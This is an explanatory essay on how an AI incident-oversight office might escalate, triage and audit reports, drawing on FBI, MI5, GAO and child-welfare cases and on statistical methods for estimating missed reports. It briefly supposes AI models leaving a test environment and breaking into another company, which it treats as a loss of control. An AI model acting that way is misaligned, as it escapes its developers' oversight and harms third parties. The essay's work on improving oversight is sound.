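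1. Check that AI helped cause the incident.
2. Exclude areas outside the scheme, such as military use.
3. Escalate at once if the incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control.
4. Otherwise, decide whether to judge the event alone or as part of a pattern.
5. Rate the severity of the harm on a five-level scale.
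6. If the harm is below the threshold, ask whether countries need to cooperate to stop it spreading.
7. Ask whether any irreversible harm has consequences beyond the country where it happened.
8. Send an alert about a near miss if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries may share.

If models left a test environment and broke into another company, that would arguably count as a loss of control at the third step, so nobody would have to wait for a damage estimate.

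Gomez and Machado tested the criteria on real incidents and compared them with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They found three weaknesses in laws that rely on developers to escalate. A rule that requires a report only once harm is confirmed may never produce a timely report of stolen model weights, because the developer can't see what the thief does with them. Rules written for single incidents can miss harm that builds up over many events, such as large-scale manipulation. Some legal tests are also too hard to apply quickly. For example, an engineer handling an emergency can't easily tell whether it infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

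One suggestion is to choose measurable substitutes for such tests in advance. To detect patterns, companies would also have to share data in compatible formats. Shared data could still miss some threats, because some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. Governments would still have to agree on who receives an international alert and how quickly that person must respond.

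### The case against low thresholds

Escalating almost everything, though tempting after Washington and Tumbler Ridge, could lead recipients to stop responding, as the control tower's own alerts suggest. The tower's software sounds an alert when two aircraft seem to be on a collision course, and research cited by Homendy estimates that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. Controllers around airports didn't respond to 44% of these alerts, often because the situation had already resolved itself. In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions.

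This alarm fatigue may not have affected the outcome, since the controller responded about six seconds after the final alert, after first dealing with another helicopter. But the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, and the NTSB wants the system to distinguish urgent conflicts. An AI office should also mark urgent warnings distinctly, so that a report of a stolen model doesn't arrive in the same kind of email as a report of a rude chatbot.

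When the report is about a person, a false alarm can hurt someone. Police may turn up at the home of a novelist or of a teenager who was venting, and a visit can frighten a family or turn violent. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to it, and some of them could then miss out on encouragement to get help.

Suppose a company's software flags 50,000 accounts in a year for talk of violence, and 10 of the users are planning an attack. The police can properly look into 300 referrals. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.)

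| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless people referred | 250 | 1,000 |
| Total referrals | 256 | 1,009 |
| Attackers the police look into | 6 | About 3, if they pick at random |

The loose rule sends the police three more attackers but halves the number of attackers they investigate, and it exposes another 750 harmless people to suspicion. Police who can rank the referrals well would do better, and police with enough officers would find more attackers under the loose rule. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore ask the police how many referrals they can handle.

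A company can also set a different evidence threshold for each step. Weak evidence is enough to ask a specialist to reread a conversation, because this takes perhaps half an hour and nobody outside the company learns the user's name. Calling the police should require much stronger evidence, although the company shouldn't wait until it knows a date and a target. Under the same approach, one credible report of a model fault would be enough to start a test within a day, while a public recall would require either confirmation of the fault by the test or an immediate danger to life.

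## Checking the reports that were set aside

An overseer learns about its false alarms because someone investigates each flagged report and finds nothing serious in some of them. Nobody investigates the reports that staff set aside, so a miss comes to light only if harm follows and someone connects it with the earlier report. An office that learns only from its own cases will therefore tend to set aside too many reports, because it sees all of its false alarms but few of its misses.

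### How little a clean audit proves

The most direct check is to pick some set-aside reports at random and investigate them. The imaginary office receives 1,000 reports a month, investigates 600 a year and sets aside the other 11,400. Suppose auditors investigate 300 of those and find nothing serious.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains to surgeons how to interpret a result like this. If a share p of the reports is serious, the chance that 300 random picks are all harmless is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time is:

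(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

Statisticians call this shortcut, 3 divided by the number checked, the rule of three. Here it means that up to 1% of the set-aside reports, or 114, could be serious. The office receives only 120 serious reports a year, so the clean audit rules out very little. In this example, the office finds about 50 of the 120, which leaves 70 in the pile, and an audit of 300 would miss all 70 about 15% of the time. To rule out 10 or more serious reports in the pile with the same confidence, auditors would have to investigate about 2,950 reports, nearly five times as many as the office investigates in a year.

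The possible number of misses grows with the number of reports set aside. In *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI's deputy director told senators that the bureau's tip line took about 765,000 calls in 2017. WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* gives his estimate that one call in 10 becomes a lead. If an audit of 300 of the other 690,000 or so calls found no misses, there could still be almost 7,000 among them.

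The upper limit is a worst case, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that relying on it later can lead to bad decisions. An office that planned for 114 misses might take too many investigators off new reports. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever else is known. For example, if last year's audit found 2 serious reports in 300 and nothing has changed since, the office could pool the two years to get 2 in 600, or about 38 misses.

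### Checking more reports near the cut-off

Auditors can learn more from 300 investigations if they concentrate on reports that almost qualified. The office's screen flagged 696 of the set-aside reports, but staff had no time for them. It never flagged the other 10,704. Suppose the auditors take 150 from each group:

| Group | Reports | Serious (unknown to the auditors) | Investigated | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
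|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged but not investigated | 696 | 58 | 150 | 12.5 | 4.64 |
| Never flagged | 10,704 | 12 | 150 | 0.2 | 71.4 |

The last column is the inverse of a report's chance of selection. A flagged report had a 150 in 696 chance, so each serious one the auditors find stands for 696 ÷ 150 = 4.64 serious reports in the flagged group. If they find 12, they estimate that 12 × 4.64 ≈ 56 were missed there, close to the true 58. A random audit would find about two serious reports in the whole pile, each counting as 38, so finding one more or one fewer by chance would change the estimate by 38.

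The drawback is that auditors learn less about the reports that were never flagged. If they check 150 of these and find no misses, the miss rate could still be 2%, or 214 reports, and finding a single miss would add 71 to the estimate. Auditors shouldn't ignore this group, because a strange but accurate report that nobody understood is probably in it.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which handles complaints about unpaid wages. *Department Of Labor* (Kutz and Meyer, 2009) describes random samples of 115 from 10,855 cases that staff had tried to settle by phone and 115 from 21,468 other cases. Staff had handled 5.2% of the first group and 18.8% of the second inadequately, for example by starting too late or giving up when an employer refused to pay. Weighting these rates by group size gives about 4,600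 inadequately handled cases, or 14% of the two groups combined. A simple average of the two rates gives 12%, which is too low because the group with the higher rate was twice as large.

The sample of set-aside reports to be rechecked has to be random. In January 2017, a man the FBI had already assessed attacked Fort Lauderdale airport, and the bureau then reviewed all the counterterrorism assessments it had closed in the previous three years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent* (2020) reports that 6% of them needed more work. Managers at headquarters had to double-check a sample, but they could choose the files, and one admitted choosing "easy" ones. Field offices did nothing about nearly 40% of the deficient assessments for 18 months.

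Occasionally an agency checks every report it set aside. In 2013 Arizona discovered that a screening team had dismissed thousands of reports of child abuse and neglect. Flanagan (2014), who ran the state's new child safety department, reported that caseworkers eventually investigated all 6,596, and that 350 cases (5.3%) led to the removal of children. Not all of these removals resulted from the review. According to *Hundreds Of Ignored Child Abuse Complaints Led To Removals* (Blumberg, 2014), at least 316 of the first 385 children removed were taken after someone complained again.

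### Planting test reports

Auditors who work from stored files can't find a report that staff never stored. To catch such omissions, someone outside the triage team can write a test report that deserves attention, send it through the normal channel and track what happens to it.

GAO's investigators submitted 10 made-up complaints to the Wage and Hour Division, with colleagues posing as the employers. The division investigated one properly and never recorded five. One of those five alleged that children were using dangerous machinery at a meat-packing plant. Four months later nobody had investigated that complaint, although child labour was meant to be a top priority. GAO's audit of closed cases made the division look better because it covered only complaints that had been entered in the database.

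Ten tests give a very rough estimate. With one success in 10, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even if an office catches 27 of 30 test reports, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. That range assumes that staff can't recognise the tests and that the tests are about as difficult as real serious reports.

An AI overseer could test its triage with fake reports that describe, in an ordinary user's words, faults that a company has confirmed but not made public. Someone with authority must know which reports are fake, so that a test never leads to a police visit or a recall.

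### A second reader

A second reader can catch what the first one overlooks, provided that neither sees the other's verdict. The best evidence comes from scientists who review medical literature, because they skim thousands of summaries to find a few relevant studies. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, randomly assigned summaries to 280 people and compared their choices with two finished reviews:

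| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Specificity | 79.2% | 68.7% |

At those rates, the office with 1,000 reports a month would catch about one more of its 10 serious reports and raise about 100 more false alarms. If the readers' mistakes had been unrelated, two readers would have missed only 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%), so some summaries were probably hard for everyone.

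The benefit of a second reader varies. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single readers missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. The extra time is easier to predict. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, using one reader instead of two saves about 60% of the time, so two readers take about two and a half times as long. An office that doesn't have time for this could have a second person read a random tenth of its reports and look at which kinds the two readers disagree about.

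### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture-recapture can estimate how many problems never produced a report. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose users report 40 different serious faults in a model over a year, outside researchers report 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. Users found 12 of the researchers' 30 faults, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the faults, the total is:

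40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different faults, so about 42 are on neither list. The same calculation works for two people who read the same reports independently.

Razzak and Luby (1998) applied the method to police and ambulance records of road accidents in Karachi. They estimated that the official figures included only 56% of deaths and 4% of serious injuries.

The method assumes that the two channels work independently, that every fault is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that staff match the lists correctly. If researchers get their ideas from users' complaints, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If staff recognise only 6 of the 12 matches, the estimate doubles to 200. The estimate also leaves out faults that only employees can see, because they cannot appear on either list.

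### Working back from accidents

After every serious incident, an overseer should search its old reports for warnings. The FBI did this after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, and found two tips about him. The Justice Department's inspector general identified at least six attacks by people the bureau had already assessed or investigated.

These searches find real misses and often show what went wrong, but they can't establish a miss rate. One can infer little about the quality of the FBI's decisions from six attackers without knowing how many similar people it cleared correctly. The searches also overlook every miss that happened to cause no harm, and among hazard reports those could be most of the misses.

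An earlier report about an attacker doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. Salman Abedi, who bombed Manchester Arena in May 2017, was a former subject of interest to MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. According to The Independent, a retired MI5 officer who wrote an expert report found the decisions to close Abedi's case reasonable given the intelligence at the time. Reviewers can limit hindsight bias by mixing the old report with 20 similar ones that led to no harm and asking readers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would investigate.

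### When to reopen a closed report

The FBI received the first Parkland tip in September 2017, about a YouTube comment in which a user named Nikolas Cruz said he would become a school shooter. An agent concluded that he couldn't identify the commenter, and closed the lead. In January 2018 a family friend called to say that Cruz had bought weapons, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The operator found the closed lead, talked to a supervisor and closed the new tip too. According to the House Oversight Committee, nobody documented their conversation.

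The caller had identified the person behind the comment, which the first investigation could not do. An earlier closure should therefore count against a new report only if someone checked the same claim and found it false. Closing a report because the user could not be identified, or because no one had time to investigate, is not evidence of safety. Even a proper check of an AI system may stop being valid when the developer changes the model.

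Someone other than the person who closed a report should decide whether to reopen it. Before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, an FBI agent closed an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the bombers, but set up an alert in case he travelled abroad. Tsarnaev later went to Russia. The agent may never have received the alert, but he told investigators that he wouldn't have acted on it because he had closed the assessment. His supervisors, however, considered the trip significant.

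Reopening a case also needs a deadline. A review had flagged Abedi as one of almost 700 closed subjects who deserved another look, but when he carried out the bombing, MI5's scheduled discussion of him was still nine days away. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2018) concluded that MI5's systems had moved too slowly.

According to Anderson (2019), in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*, MI5 and the police now assess new intelligence about a closed subject in the same way as intelligence about a new threat. Previously, such intelligence could go "untriaged and unread". Anderson also points out that the staff who do this are not available for priority investigations. An AI overseer could limit the staff time this takes by reopening a report only when a new one comes from an independent source or fills a gap in the old one.

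Rechecking reports about people also raises civil liberties concerns. Some FBI offices searched their databases again for everyone in their closed files, and reopened some assessments as a result. The bureau's lawyers had advised against this because of those concerns. An overseer needs a better reason to keep searching a user's conversations than to retest a chatbot, which it can do as often as it likes.

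### Which figures to publish

Five figures would tell outsiders a lot about how well an office handles its reports. Staff could manipulate all of them:

| Figure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reading, for the typical report and the slowest tenth | Start the clock late, or open each file for a few seconds | Start the clock when the report arrives, and time the planted reports |
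| Age of the backlog | Move old reports into another category | Count each report until someone makes a decision on it |
| Share closed with a written reason | Paste the same sentence into every file | Compare a random sample of reasons with the files |
| Audit findings, with the sample size and the upper limit on misses | Choose easy files, or narrow the definition of "serious" | Have an outsider fix the definition and draw the sample |
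| Share of closed reports that staff reopen | Refuse to reopen reports, so that closures look sound | Set no target, and publish the figure beside the audit findings |

The FBI adopted the last measure after its review of closed assessments. It is the hardest of the five to interpret, because a high figure could mean careless closures or a good system for correcting them.

Some of this gaming has already happened. In 2014 Arizona's child safety department had a backlog of 13,024 cases, and a spokeswoman said that staff had "activated" about 11,500 of them. According to This Is Tucson, "activated" meant only that each case now had a caseworker. At the Wage and Hour Division, one region handled 57% of the recorded attempts to settle complaints by phone. Its policy was to leave unsuccessful attempts out of the database, which inflated its success rate. Managers used those rates to judge the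 division's performance.
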